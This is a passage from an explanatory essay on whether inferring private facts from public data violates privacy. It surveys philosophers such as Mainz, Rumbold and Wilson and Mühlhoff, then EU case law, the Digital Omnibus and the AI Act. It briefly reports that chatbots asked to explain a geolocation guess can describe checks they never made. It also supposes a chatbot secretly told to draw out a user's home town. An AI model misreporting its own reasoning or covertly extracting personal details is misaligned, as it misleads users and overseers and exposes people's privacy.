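The sceptic argues that anyone may read the comment in the hook-turn example, because the commuter chose to post it, and anyone may look up that Melbourne has hook turns. On this view, combining the two takes nothing from the commuter, and nobody would accuse a well-travelled neighbour of prying for doing it.

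Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends an "Inference Principle", under which someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, and Tom infers that Smith's kidneys don't work, which Smith didn't realise he was revealing. In another, Jones tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, has trained a model on public data and found that owners of that truck usually vote Republican. Jones wants to keep his vote secret, but Mainz holds that Tim may use the model to infer it.

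Mainz borrows the reasoning from Robert Nozick, who argued that a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just starting point by just steps. If Tom learned each fact legitimately, it is hard to see which step could have violated Smith's privacy. Mainz adds that if Tom wronged Smith merely by drawing a conclusion, then a thought could violate someone's rights, which few philosophers accept. In her influential 1975 article *The Right to Privacy*, Judith Jarvis Thomson denied that anyone violates a man's right to privacy "by simply knowing something about him".

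Neither argument settles whether inference violates privacy. Nozick's principle requires every step to be just, and whether inference is a just step is the question in dispute. The argument about thoughts defends Tom, who could hardly avoid his conclusion, but Tim chose to run a program. Mainz replies that Tim only reads the computer's output, but someone who X-rays a neighbour's safe also only reads a machine's output. The sceptic's case for Tim therefore depends on his having obtained the data legitimately.

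Mainz accepts that if Tom had asked about the dialysis to find out about Smith's kidneys, knowing that Smith would object, he might have obtained the information by deceit, and under this condition the principle would not protect him. It would also not protect a chatbot with secret instructions to steer a friendly conversation towards the user's home town. Mainz is willing to concede that companies obtained much of their data illegitimately, and that they may use inferences wrongfully.

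### What people give up when they post

In 2014 Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity in the UK and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. Anyone could have it scan the public tweets of the people they followed and send an alert when someone seemed distressed. The app did not tell those people it was monitoring them. Samaritans said that "user privacy is not an issue" because the tweets were public, but many Twitter users disagreed, and the charity withdrew the app nine days after launch.

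Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, argue that Samaritans confused making information public with waiving a right over it. People can only waive a right intentionally, so someone who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in a car has not given the car away. Likewise, someone who publishes one fact keeps their right over a second fact that can be inferred from it, unless they meant to publish that too.

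Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs to research. She doesn't realise that a specialist can tell from it that she has a rare disorder, which she wants to keep secret. Brian, a researcher, works this out and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson hold that Brian violates her right to privacy, even though she published the DNA deliberately.

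They accept an awkward consequence. If Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party and he makes an effort to deduce her illness from her stories, he infringes her right even if he tells nobody. They limit this in three ways:

- People have no duty to avoid conclusions they can't help drawing. If a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a chef, one taste of his cooking may give him away.
- An infringement can be justified overall, as when a detective looks into a suspect's private life. Rumbold and Wilson call it a violation only when it is wrong all things considered.
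- The duty covers only facts that the observer has reason to think the person wants to keep private. They would therefore allow researchers to detect flu from tweets, but not suicidal thoughts.

Mainz objects that people can sometimes waive a right by accident. On some accounts consent is an act of communication, so a person can communicate it without intending to. Mainz adds that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share. But people can know this in general without knowing what a particular post reveals. The survey by Wang, Taft and colleagues showed that most people judge that badly, and anyone who knows this can't reasonably treat a post as consent to whatever a model infers from it.

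Mainz also objects that the duty is too demanding. If Tim knows in advance that he will guess Jones's politics as soon as he hears about the truck, he would apparently have to look away from the driveway and put his fingers in his ears. This is a real problem for a theory about neighbours, but it matters much less for software, because nobody feeds several hundred of a stranger's comments to a model by reflex, and refraining takes no effort.

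Rumbold and Wilson's test also depends on what an observer can reasonably be expected to know. An Orthodox Jewish woman may consider a picture of her uncovered hair private, while a neighbour in an English village sees nothing sensitive in it. Rumbold and Wilson reply that observers should consider whether someone might belong to a minority with different norms. A company whose model can infer a woman's religion from her posts has little excuse for not knowing what followers of that religion keep private.

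### Beliefs that are only probable, or false

Most of the conclusions a model draws about people are statistical. For example, it might infer that someone who complains about hook turns in English probably lives in Melbourne, because most people who do so live there. Such evidence can justify a high degree of confidence (what philosophers call a credence), but arguably not outright belief. In *Don't Look*, a doctoral dissertation on the morality of privacy, Munch (2021) asks whether drawing a merely probable conclusion about someone can violate their privacy.

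Munch argues that inferring a fact from public information can violate privacy. The argument starts from why people object to familiar violations, such as X-raying someone's safe. One reason is that people may misuse what they find, and they can also misuse a confident guess. An employer who is 90% sure that an applicant is pregnant can reject her as easily as one who has seen the test result. Munch calls the interest at stake "credal privacy".

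Mainz replies that the person with the X-ray machine obtained the evidence illegitimately, whereas the person making a statistical guess may not have. That may explain why X-rays seem worse, but the applicant loses the job either way. A harder problem for Munch is how confident an inference must be to violate someone's privacy. An insurer can profit from knowing that a customer has a 30% chance of being ill, yet everyone has some rough idea of everyone else's chances of illness.

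Philosophers also disagree about whether an inference must be true to violate privacy. Munch imagines a gay man who, judging by the available evidence, is almost certainly straight. One could say that he has lost no privacy because the evidence misleads people about him, or that they have still learned a truth about how likely he is to be straight given that evidence. Munch does not decide between these views. Mainz finds the idea that a false belief about someone could violate their privacy strange, and considers only correct inferences.

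Another of Munch's arguments suggests how a false inference could still violate privacy. Trying to uncover someone's secrets can be wrong because of what the attempt might have revealed, regardless of what it did reveal. A person who breaks into a colleague's desk to read her diary has pried even if the drawer is empty. By the same reasoning, a person who asks a model whether the colleague is gay has pried even if the answer is wrong. If she is then denied a promotion because of that answer, she also has a complaint of discrimination.

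Munch has since defended a broader theory, the "inquiry account", which ties violations of the right to privacy to the act of trying to find something out. *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy* rejects this account and argues that the puzzle it was meant to solve has a simple answer that also applies to other rights.

### From a holiday photograph to a home address

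In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which Rumbold and Wilson summarise, people respect privacy when information flows according to the norms of its setting. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss test results with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Nissenbaum rejects the assumption that information is simply either private or public. She describes a flow using five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is passed on (the "transmission principle").

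Suppose a woman posts a public album of her holiday in Portugal, and the first picture shows her suitcases outside her front door. A stranger uses a model to work out her address from the picture.

| Parameter | The album | The address |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman | The woman and anyone who lives with her |
| Sender | The woman | Nobody, because the model produced it |
| Recipient | Friends and anyone curious about the trip | A stranger looking for her house |
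| Type of information | Where she went and what she saw | Where she lives, and that she is away |
| Transmission principle | She chose what to show | The stranger worked it out without her knowledge |

All five have changed, so the theory can explain why she has a complaint even though she made the picture public. It also distinguishes her case from similar ones. A friend who recognises the door from visiting the house learns nothing new about where she lives. If she goes missing and her family uses the album to trace her, she would probably accept the recipients and the purpose.

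The theory is hard to apply here because it describes information passing between people, and nobody passed on the address. One could treat the inference as a flow from the woman to the stranger, but then one must decide which norm governs it. Medicine and friendship have old and fairly settled norms, but there are hardly any yet for what a stranger may ask a model about a photograph.

Rumbold and Wilson discuss an older program called Creepy, which collected a person's tweets and photographs and mapped the coordinates stored with them. The map showed clusters around the person's home and workplace. They think tracking someone this way is clearly wrong, partly because many users didn't know their phones recorded the location. Someone who removes the coordinates from a photo but overlooks a revealing street sign is in much the same position as those users.

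### When other people's disclosures give someone away

Asking each person for consent is the usual way to justify using their data, but it fails when a model learns from some people how to recognise a trait in others. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few who agree to disclose a trait effectively decide for everyone else.

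The American retailer Target learned to predict which customers were pregnant. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2021) explains how such systems work. A shop tracks purchases through loyalty schemes or credit cards. When some customers start buying baby products, it looks at what they bought earlier and finds patterns that set them apart from other shoppers. It can then look for the same patterns in the purchases of a woman who has told nobody she is pregnant.

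A small share of customers can be enough to reveal the pattern. In a second article, also called *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) notes that if only a small percentage of Facebook's more than two billion users stated their sexual orientation, the company would still have several million examples to learn from. It could then guess the orientation of users who had deliberately left the field blank. Anonymising the examples would not prevent this, because the guesses depend only on the pattern. Mühlhoff concludes that people who agree to such uses of their data also decide for others.

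Facebook can also infer things about people who never joined it. Mainz considers a case in which the company infers a non-user's politics from those of her friends, and argues that this does not violate her privacy, since people draw such conclusions about each other's friends all the time. If there was a violation, it happened earlier, when users gave Facebook their friends' contact details without permission. But asking permission would not fully solve the problem, because even if her friends had asked before sharing her number, nobody could ask everyone whom a pattern might later expose.

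It is less clear who should bear the resulting duty. In the first article, Mühlhoff argues that all users share it and should make sure their data don't help others mistreat people. Taken literally, this would mean that a gay man should hide his sexuality online so that a model can't learn from him to recognise closeted men. It is fairer to put the duty on whoever applies the learned pattern to a particular person, and the 2023 article moves in that direction by focusing on the power of large companies.

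### Predictive privacy

Mühlhoff's own definition does not depend on whether the information used was public. In the 2021 version, a prediction violates someone's predictive privacy if it concerns sensitive information and draws on data about many other people, is made without the person's knowledge or against their will, and leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. The prediction does not have to be correct.

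Under Mühlhoff's definitions, a prediction is not automatically wrong in itself, though people sometimes read them that way. The 2021 article leaves open whether a prediction does any wrong if nobody acts on it. The 2023 version is stricter because it requires only that the prediction could result in unequal treatment.

Mühlhoff argues that accuracy doesn't matter because of a "prediction gap". A model trained on many people produces probabilities, for example that 70% of customers like this one repay their loans. To make a decision, the lender has to bet on whether this customer will repay. Mühlhoff thinks it is generally wrong to treat people on the basis of such bets, even reasonable ones.

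The theory easily covers the man whom a model wrongly labels gay, since he doesn't have to show that anyone learned something true about him. But it also covers the predictions about individuals that doctors and insurers act on, and Mühlhoff accepts that society must weigh predictive privacy against beneficial uses. The theory also fits language models imperfectly. Target's system compared each shopper with other shoppers, whereas GPT-4 placed the commuter in Melbourne mainly from knowledge of a traffic rule.

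### Does scale change the moral question?

Mainz says it makes "no principled difference" that Facebook draws inferences about many people, or that its inferences are sometimes more accurate than a neighbour's. Mühlhoff disagrees. Bank advisers and personnel managers have always guessed about people, but a company with a predictive model can apply it to millions of people at almost no extra cost. Mühlhoff thinks this gives a few companies a new kind of power over everyone else, which no single person's complaint can capture.

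Mainz is right about a single inference, because a harmless deduction about one person's politics does not become wrong when someone makes the same deduction about a second person. But some harms grow faster than the number of inferences. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can apply elsewhere, but that doesn't help if every employer buys and acts on the same prediction.

The cost of identifying someone also affects what risks they can be said to have accepted. Someone who complained about their boss under a pseudonym in 2015 took the risk that a determined investigator might identify them, at a price few people would pay. They did not agree to a search that costs a few dollars. Even if people can waive a right by accident, it is hard to see how a post could have communicated consent to a search that nobody could then carry out.

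### Where the positions agree

The theories disagree more about principles than about cases. All of them can condemn a stalker who works out a woman's address, because Mainz defends only the inference, not what the stalker does with it. None of them justifies a company tricking people into revealing the information it draws inferences from. All of them can also allow a detective to draw conclusions about a suspect, or researchers to track flu from tweets without naming anyone.

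These accounts disagree about a profile that a company builds from lawfully obtained data and stores without acting on it. On Mainz's view, the company needs no justification. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, it needs one if it has reason to think that people would want the facts kept private, and Munch's argument tends to support the same conclusion. Mühlhoff's first definition covers the profile only once a decision follows, while the second covers it as soon as it could lead to unequal treatment.

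Mainz and Munch therefore give lawmakers conflicting advice. Mainz concludes that data protection rules should probably not cover inferences from legitimately obtained information. Munch suggests there may be a compelling case for banning the use of algorithms to predict private matters where nobody has a legitimate reason to use them.

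## Does European data protection law cover inferred facts?

European data protection law covers inferences, contrary to Mainz's advice. Under the GDPR, a conclusion about an identifiable person is personal data even if nobody collected it, and a conclusion about someone's health or sexuality usually gets the stricter protection of special category data. The law is weaker on what people can do about these conclusions. Its drafters mostly had in mind records that an organisation gathers and keeps, whereas a model can produce a fact about someone, show it to one user and store nothing.

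Many of the answers come from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law when national courts ask it to.

### Is an inference personal data?

Article 4(1) covers any information "relating to" an identifiable person. In *YS and Others* (2014) the CJEU read this phrase narrowly. Three people who had applied to live in the Netherlands asked to see the internal memos in which officials had analysed their cases. The Court held that details such as their names and birth dates were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not, because it described how the authority applied the law. The Court reasoned that people have a right of access so that they can check their data, and that an applicant can't check a legal analysis for accuracy.

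In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were both his personal data. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had asked for his script after failing the exam. The ruling greatly weakens the argument that a model's conclusion about someone is the company's own analysis rather than that person's data. The court read "any information" to include opinions and assessments, which relate to a person if their content, purpose or effect links them to that person. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) points out that any one of these three criteria is enough. GPT-4's guess that a commuter lives in Melbourne qualifies by its content alone.

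The two rulings are hard to reconcile, since an official who finds an applicant's story implausible is also assessing a person. But in *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), a case about an Austrian credit agency, the CJEU held more directly that personal data include information that results from processing, such as an assessment of someone's creditworthiness. EU regulators have said since 2007 that information doesn't have to be true to be personal data, so the definition also covers a model's false inference that a man is gay.

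General knowledge is not personal data until someone applies it to a person. *Tell me something new* (Custers and Vrabec, 2024) gives the example that "55% of all teenagers are gamers" is not personal data, but the statement that John, a teenager, has a 55% chance of being a gamer is. Likewise, a model's information about hook turns is not personal data about the commuter, but its answer about the commuter is personal data if the commuter is identifiable. The GDPR applies even if nobody stores the answer, because it covers any automated processing of personal data.

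Whether someone is identifiable can depend on who is asking. The CJEU's *EDPS v SRB* (2025) arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors to comment, and passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. It had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive them. The law firm Jones Day (2025) summarises the main holdings:

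- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it.
- Pseudonymised data are not always personal data for whoever receives them.
- The duty to inform people applies when the controller collects the data, so the Board had to judge it from its own position and not from Deloitte's.

The ruling interpreted a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data the same way as the GDPR. Under the ruling, a pseudonymous comment can be personal data for the forum that holds the writer's email address but not for a firm that has no realistic way to identify the writer.

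The range of realistic ways to identify someone is changing. Recital 26, in the GDPR's preamble, considers the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify a person, taking into account factors such as cost, time and available technology. Whether data counts as anonymous therefore depends partly on practical obscurity, which shrinks as searches get cheaper. A company that could run an agent like Lermen and colleagues' for a few dollars per person can't easily claim that it couldn't identify the people who wrote its "anonymous" posts, so a dataset may become personal data without anyone changing it. The company's claim would be stronger if those people had been careful about what they revealed.

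### Is an inferred sensitive trait special category data?

Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal traits such as political opinions or religion, or that concern health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but a company's "legitimate interests", which can justify processing other personal data under Article 6, are not. A company therefore cannot rely on those interests alone to process an inference that Article 9 covers.

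The leading case is the CJEU's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). Lithuanian law required people who ran publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and the state ethics commission published the declarations online. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, the declarations included information about a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", and the commission sanctioned the applicant for not filing a declaration. Most readers could infer a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name.

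The CJEU held that publishing such details was processing of special category data. Article 9 extends to data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information concerning a natural person", as quoted in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* by the Irish law firm Matheson. Part of the Court's reasoning, as the law firm Wiggin explains, was that a narrower reading would have protected some types of sensitive data more than others, because Article 9 says "revealing" for some traits and "concerning" for others.

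In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court considered Meta's practice of linking people's visits to other websites and apps with their Facebook accounts. Visits to a dating site or a political party's page can reveal a sensitive trait. The Court held that Article 9 applies when they do, even if the information is incorrect or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. If a company collects sensitive data together with other data and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings all of the data under the prohibition.

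In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a competitor sued a German pharmacist who sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon. Although a buyer might have been shopping for a relative, the CJEU held that the order details were health data because a certain degree of probability that the medicine was for the customer was enough.

Taken literally, these rulings put almost everything under Article 9, because models can now infer so much. Kosinski and colleagues could infer sexuality from Facebook Likes, most of which had no obvious connection with it. If every list of Likes, comment history and photograph of a living room is "liable indirectly to reveal" something sensitive, most websites would need explicit consent for nearly everything they do, and would probably ignore the rule.

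The Court has held that neither the company's intention nor the truth of the inference affects whether data count as special category data. The rule may be limited by how strongly the data point to the trait. An order for hay fever tablets makes it much more likely that the customer has hay fever, while liking a page about curly fries barely changes the odds that a person has any given trait. But the Court has set no threshold, so it is unclear whether the 47% precision in Wang and Kosinski's worked example would be enough to make a man's photographs special category data.

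The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, offered a more workable limit in its 2021 guidelines on targeting social media users. Holding a lot of data that could reveal sensitive traits does not by itself trigger Article 9 if the platform draws no such inferences and takes steps to prevent them. Sorting users by religion does trigger it, even if the sorting is wrong. The guidelines are older than *OT* and bind no court, but on this reading Article 9 applies when someone asks the model whether a person is gay, which is when the risk arises. An AI company that let its model answer would then need an exception from Article 9, if the company counts as the controller.

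Article 9 also has an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, which could matter to anyone profiling public posts. The CJEU reads it strictly. In the Meta case it held that visiting a website does not make any data public, and that clicking a "Like" button does so only if the user has deliberately chosen settings that show it to everyone. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned being gay at a public panel discussion. The Court held that this did not entitle Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation, gathered from outside websites and apps, to personalise advertising. This is close to Rumbold and Wilson's view that publishing one fact doesn't waive the right over another. If this protection applies to someone who announced the trait in public, it should apply more easily to someone who only posted clues to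 it.

### Rights over a conclusion

The GDPR gives people rights over their personal data, but whether each right covers inferences depends on its wording. Custers and Vrabec examined each right separately and distinguished inferred data (a trait ascribed to one person) from the categories and profiles that a company sorts people into.

| Right | Inferred data | Categories and profiles |
|---|---|---|
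| Information (Articles 12–14) | Ambiguous, possible under Article 14 | Partially |
| Access (Article 15) | Partially | Partially |
| Rectification (Article 16) | No | No |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Yes | No |
| Restriction of processing (Article 18) | Yes, while an objection is pending | Yes, while an objection is pending |
| Portability (Article 20) | Likely no | No |
| Objection and automated decisions (Articles 21–22) | Yes | Yes |

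These are two scholars' readings from early 2024, and some of them now look too pessimistic.

Article 13 of the GDPR requires a controller to notify people when it collects data from them, and Article 14 when it gets the data some other way. An inference fits neither description well, because the controller makes it. In *Másdi* (2024), a case about Hungarian Covid immunity certificates, the CJEU treated data that the controller had generated itself as falling under Article 14. A company that infers someone's illness should therefore tell them, normally within a month. Article 14 has exceptions, including one for cases where telling people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A company that had profiled a million strangers from public posts would try to use that exception.

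**Access.** Article 15 gives people the right to a copy of their data, and the Board's guidelines on access include inferred data such as a credit score. Custers and Vrabec's "partially" reflects recital 63, which protects trade secrets. With language models, the larger gap is that people can access only data the controller holds. Someone can request the files that Meta's Muse agent keeps on them, but if a recruiter asks a chatbot about an applicant's politics, reads the answer and closes the window, there may be no record for the applicant to request.

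In *Nowak*, the CJEU said that exam candidates can't use the right to correction to change wrong answers after the exam, because the script accurately records what they knew. A script could be inaccurate in other ways, for instance if the examiners had mixed up two candidates' scripts. Accuracy depends on why the controller holds the data. On this approach, "the model rates him 70% likely to be gay" may be an accurate record of the model's output even if the man is straight.

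Custers and Vrabec therefore answer "no", whereas regulators had said in 2018 that people may challenge both the category a profiler puts them in and the data behind it. Silva Gomes (2025), in *Data subject rights in the era of AI*, sides with the regulators and thinks Article 16 could be the main tool against wrong AI inferences, if courts interpret it consistently. Silva Gomes also argues that correct but misleading information is incomplete, such as a note that someone faced a lawsuit over a debt that omits the outcome, which was that they did not owe it. Article 16 lets people complete their data with a statement of their own. Custers and Vrabec suggest that the database could then hold both the company's view and the person's. Silva Gomes replies that this leaves the person with little control, since the company still decides which view to use.

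Proving that an inference is wrong is another difficulty. In *Deldits* (2025), a transgender man with refugee status in Hungary asked the asylum authority to correct the sex in its register. The CJEU held that the state could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence but could not insist on proof of surgery. The ruling helps people who have some evidence, but the man wrongly labelled gay has none.

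A controller must delete an inference if it had no legal basis for making it or no longer needs it. Deletion does little if a model can make the same inference again in a second from the same posts. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that the right to erasure assumes separate, identifiable records, while training data leave traces throughout a model. It concludes that developers have to plan for erasure when they design a model. Even a perfect solution would address only what the model retains about a person, and the hook-turn guess doesn't depend on that.

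The right to object under Article 21 applies to future processing, which makes it better suited to facts produced on demand. If a company relies on its legitimate interests to process personal data, a person can object on grounds relating to their situation, and the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. People can object to direct marketing, including the profiling behind it, without giving reasons, and the company can't refuse. But they can only object to profiling they know about.

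**Portability.** Article 20 lets people move data they have "provided" from one service to another. In 2017 guidelines, regulators interpreted this to include observed data, such as search history, but not what a company infers from either kind. Meta lets Muse users export their files, so they can take those elsewhere, but Article 20 would not require the export to include the goals Muse has inferred. This gap does less harm than the others because few people want to take a company's guesses about them to a competitor.

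### Decisions based on a score

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

For years credit agencies argued that Article 22 of the GDPR didn't apply to them because they only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions. The CJEU rejected this argument in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about Germany's largest credit agency. A woman had been refused a loan because of her score, and SCHUFA declined to explain in detail how it had calculated it. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the score, since the bank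 didn't know how it was calculated and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

A score of this kind is an inference about a person, so the ruling carries over to other predictions. If an employer rejects applicants mainly because a vendor's model rated them likely to quit, the vendor may be making the decision for legal purposes. The ruling doesn't cover cases where a manager actually weighs the rating against other evidence. It also doesn't cover harms that involve no such decision, such as the outing of a teacher or the sale of a profile to advertisers.

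*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. Showing how different data would have changed the result might meet this requirement. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

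This standard is hard for a language model to meet. A credit agency can compute what would have happened if an applicant had lived at one address for longer. A chatbot can produce a fluent explanation on request, but the geolocation tests showed that such explanations can include checks the model never made, so they may not describe the procedure a company actually applied.

### The right to reasonable inferences

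Before most of these rulings, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argued that the GDPR treats inferences as "economy class" personal data. They found that each right is weaker when the data are inferred, often because the company's trade secrets take priority. They traced this to the CJEU's view, in *YS* and *Nowak*, that data protection law is meant to check the data that go into an evaluation, while other laws, such as the rules on appealing exam results, govern the evaluation itself. People therefore have control over how others collect their data but almost none over how others use those data to judge them. Wachter and Mittelstadt considered this more important than whether an inference counts as personal data.

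Their remedy was a new right covering "high-risk" inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage reputation, or that nobody can easily verify (predictions and opinions, for example) although someone uses them for important decisions. Before drawing such inferences, a controller would have to justify:

- why it is acceptable to draw inferences from these data at all
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this purpose or decision
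- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

People could afterwards challenge an inference as unreasonable. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that lawmakers would have to balance the right against trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business.

The demand for reliability would expose a problem that the GDPR's accuracy rule can miss. In the earlier example of the agency with a 90% accurate model, each record might correctly state the model's output. But if the agency had to justify its method in advance, it would have to disclose a precision of 15.5%, which would be hard to defend as reasonable. The first demand matters more for accurate models, because a company could infer pregnancy from shopping very reliably and still have no acceptable reason to do it.

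Later scholars have mostly accepted this account of the problem but disagreed about the remedy. Custers and Vrabec agree that people learn little new when the rights are read narrowly, and they think broader readings fit the GDPR's aims better. They warn that broad readings soon conflict with trade secrets and other people's privacy, so they prefer to decide separately how broadly to read each right. Silva Gomes relies on the existing Article 16. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Opinions Can Be Incorrect (In Our Opinion)!* (2020) that the accuracy rule also applies to opinions. If they are right, some of what Wachter and Mittelstadt want is already law.

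In 2019 Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote that the legal status of inferences was heavily disputed, but CJEU rulings since then have largely settled the dispute. They asked whether a sensitive inference has to be intentional or reliable before Article 9 applies, and the Court has since said that it does not have to be intended or correct. In *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court narrowed the gaps they found in the rules on automated decisions. In *SCHUFA* it also referred to the use of appropriate statistical procedures as one of the safeguards that a law authorising such decisions should include.

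Only the reasonableness part of Wachter and Mittelstadt's case remains. No ruling requires a controller to show in advance that an inference is sound and worth drawing, except where Article 22 applies or where regulators read such a duty into the GDPR's general fairness requirement. The CJEU has treated inferences more fully as personal data but has given people little say over their quality. The proposed right to reasonable inferences would fill that gap for banks, insurers and platforms, but it would do much less against a stranger with a chatbot, who would never write the justification.

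### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which it presented as simplification. Under the most contested change, to Article 4(1), information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if someone else could. The Commission also wanted the power to specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, a leaked earlier draft also redefined sensitive data.

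Supporters saw this as writing the *SRB* ruling into the statute. *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), from the industry-backed think tank CIPL, argues for a context-dependent definition of personal data and a narrower approach to special category data, on the ground that broad definitions use up compliance budgets that companies could spend on real risks. That argument has some merit for Article 9, given how far a literal reading of *OT* would extend it. It is weaker for Article 4(1), because the Commission's version turned one holding about recipients of coded data into a general rule.

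The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the change in a joint opinion in February 2026. They wrote that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They also objected to letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data fall outside the law. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026).

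The member states sided with the regulators. For a meeting on 27 February, the Council of the EU (2026), where their governments negotiate, circulated a compromise text that dropped the new definition. The text also dropped the Commission's changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In a June report supported by Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, among others, CERRE described the redefinition as rejected and concluded that lawmakers should not pursue innovation by altering the GDPR's basic concepts.

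On 21 October the member states agreed their negotiating position, which keeps the existing definition of personal data, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A Council paper describes a new Article 29a, which would move part of recital 26, including the test of means "reasonably likely to be used", from the preamble into the binding text. The article would also require the European Data Protection Board to issue an opinion on pseudonymisation. It could be the most useful change in the package for inference, since it would oblige companies to consider what current AI tools can do before they call data anonymous.

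The same position makes AI training easier. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, that companies with a legitimate interest could train on personal data without pseudonymising it, although people could object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. The privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, called it "digital expropriation" of Europeans. This dispute is mostly about collecting data and has little to do with inference.

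The European Parliament has not agreed its position. A draft report from its civil liberties committee would delete several of the proposed relaxations (Tar, *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian member who is leading part of the work, said in July that the definition of personal data should stay as it is (Tar, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*, 2026). In October the Parliament was expecting to settle its position in February 2027, but on 7 December the Swedish employers' federation reported that negotiations there had paused because of a split within the EPP, the largest party group (Svenskt Näringsliv, *Digital Omnibus*). The GDPR's definition is therefore unchanged, and the proposed one has little support among the governments and lawmakers who would have to pass it, though nothing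 is final until the Parliament and the Council agree a text.

The Commission has also proposed letting controllers refuse or charge for access requests that they consider abusive, a less noticed change that could matter as much to people who want to know what a company has inferred about them. Without access, most people have no way to discover an inference they might want to challenge. CERRE thinks the criticism of this proposal is partly overstated, but recommends rewording it so that people can still use access to contest what AI systems conclude.

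### The AI Act's bans

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by how risky they are, goes further than the GDPR in two narrow areas by banning certain inferences even when the person consents. The bans have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data come from processing a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as the face. A company that offered something like Wang and Kosinski's classifier to guess whether a particular man was gay would break this rule. The company could argue that the classifier relies on glasses and grooming rather than the face itself, but this argument would probably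 fail because the system would still be processing facial images.

The ban does not cover inferences from text, Likes, purchases or a photograph of someone's bedroom. A model may not infer from a woman's face that she is Muslim, but this article doesn't stop it from inferring the same thing from her comments. The ban also doesn't cover inferences about health, disability, age or sex. It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and some law enforcement uses.

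The other ban, in Article 5(1)(f), covers systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre can't use voice analysis to tell whether its staff are angry, but the ban doesn't cover analysis of its customers. Physical states such as pain and tiredness don't count as emotions, so a system that detects sleepy pilots is allowed.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines limit this ban to biometric data too. The ban would cover an employer that judged employees' moods from how they typed, because typing rhythm is biometric, but not one that ran a language model over the wording of their emails. Wording alone can be revealing, as the research on mental-health conversations showed. Article 9 of the GDPR would apply to the second employer instead. Under that article, a conclusion that someone is depressed is health data, and an employee's consent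 is rarely valid because few people feel free to refuse their boss.

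## How do the United States and other countries treat inferred facts?

The United States has no equivalent of the GDPR, so how well the law protects an inferred fact depends on where the person lives and who drew the inference. Several states now regulate the inferences companies draw. The Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids police and other officials from making unreasonable searches and usually requires them to get a warrant. It limits how they gather information but does little to limit what they conclude from it.

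### California

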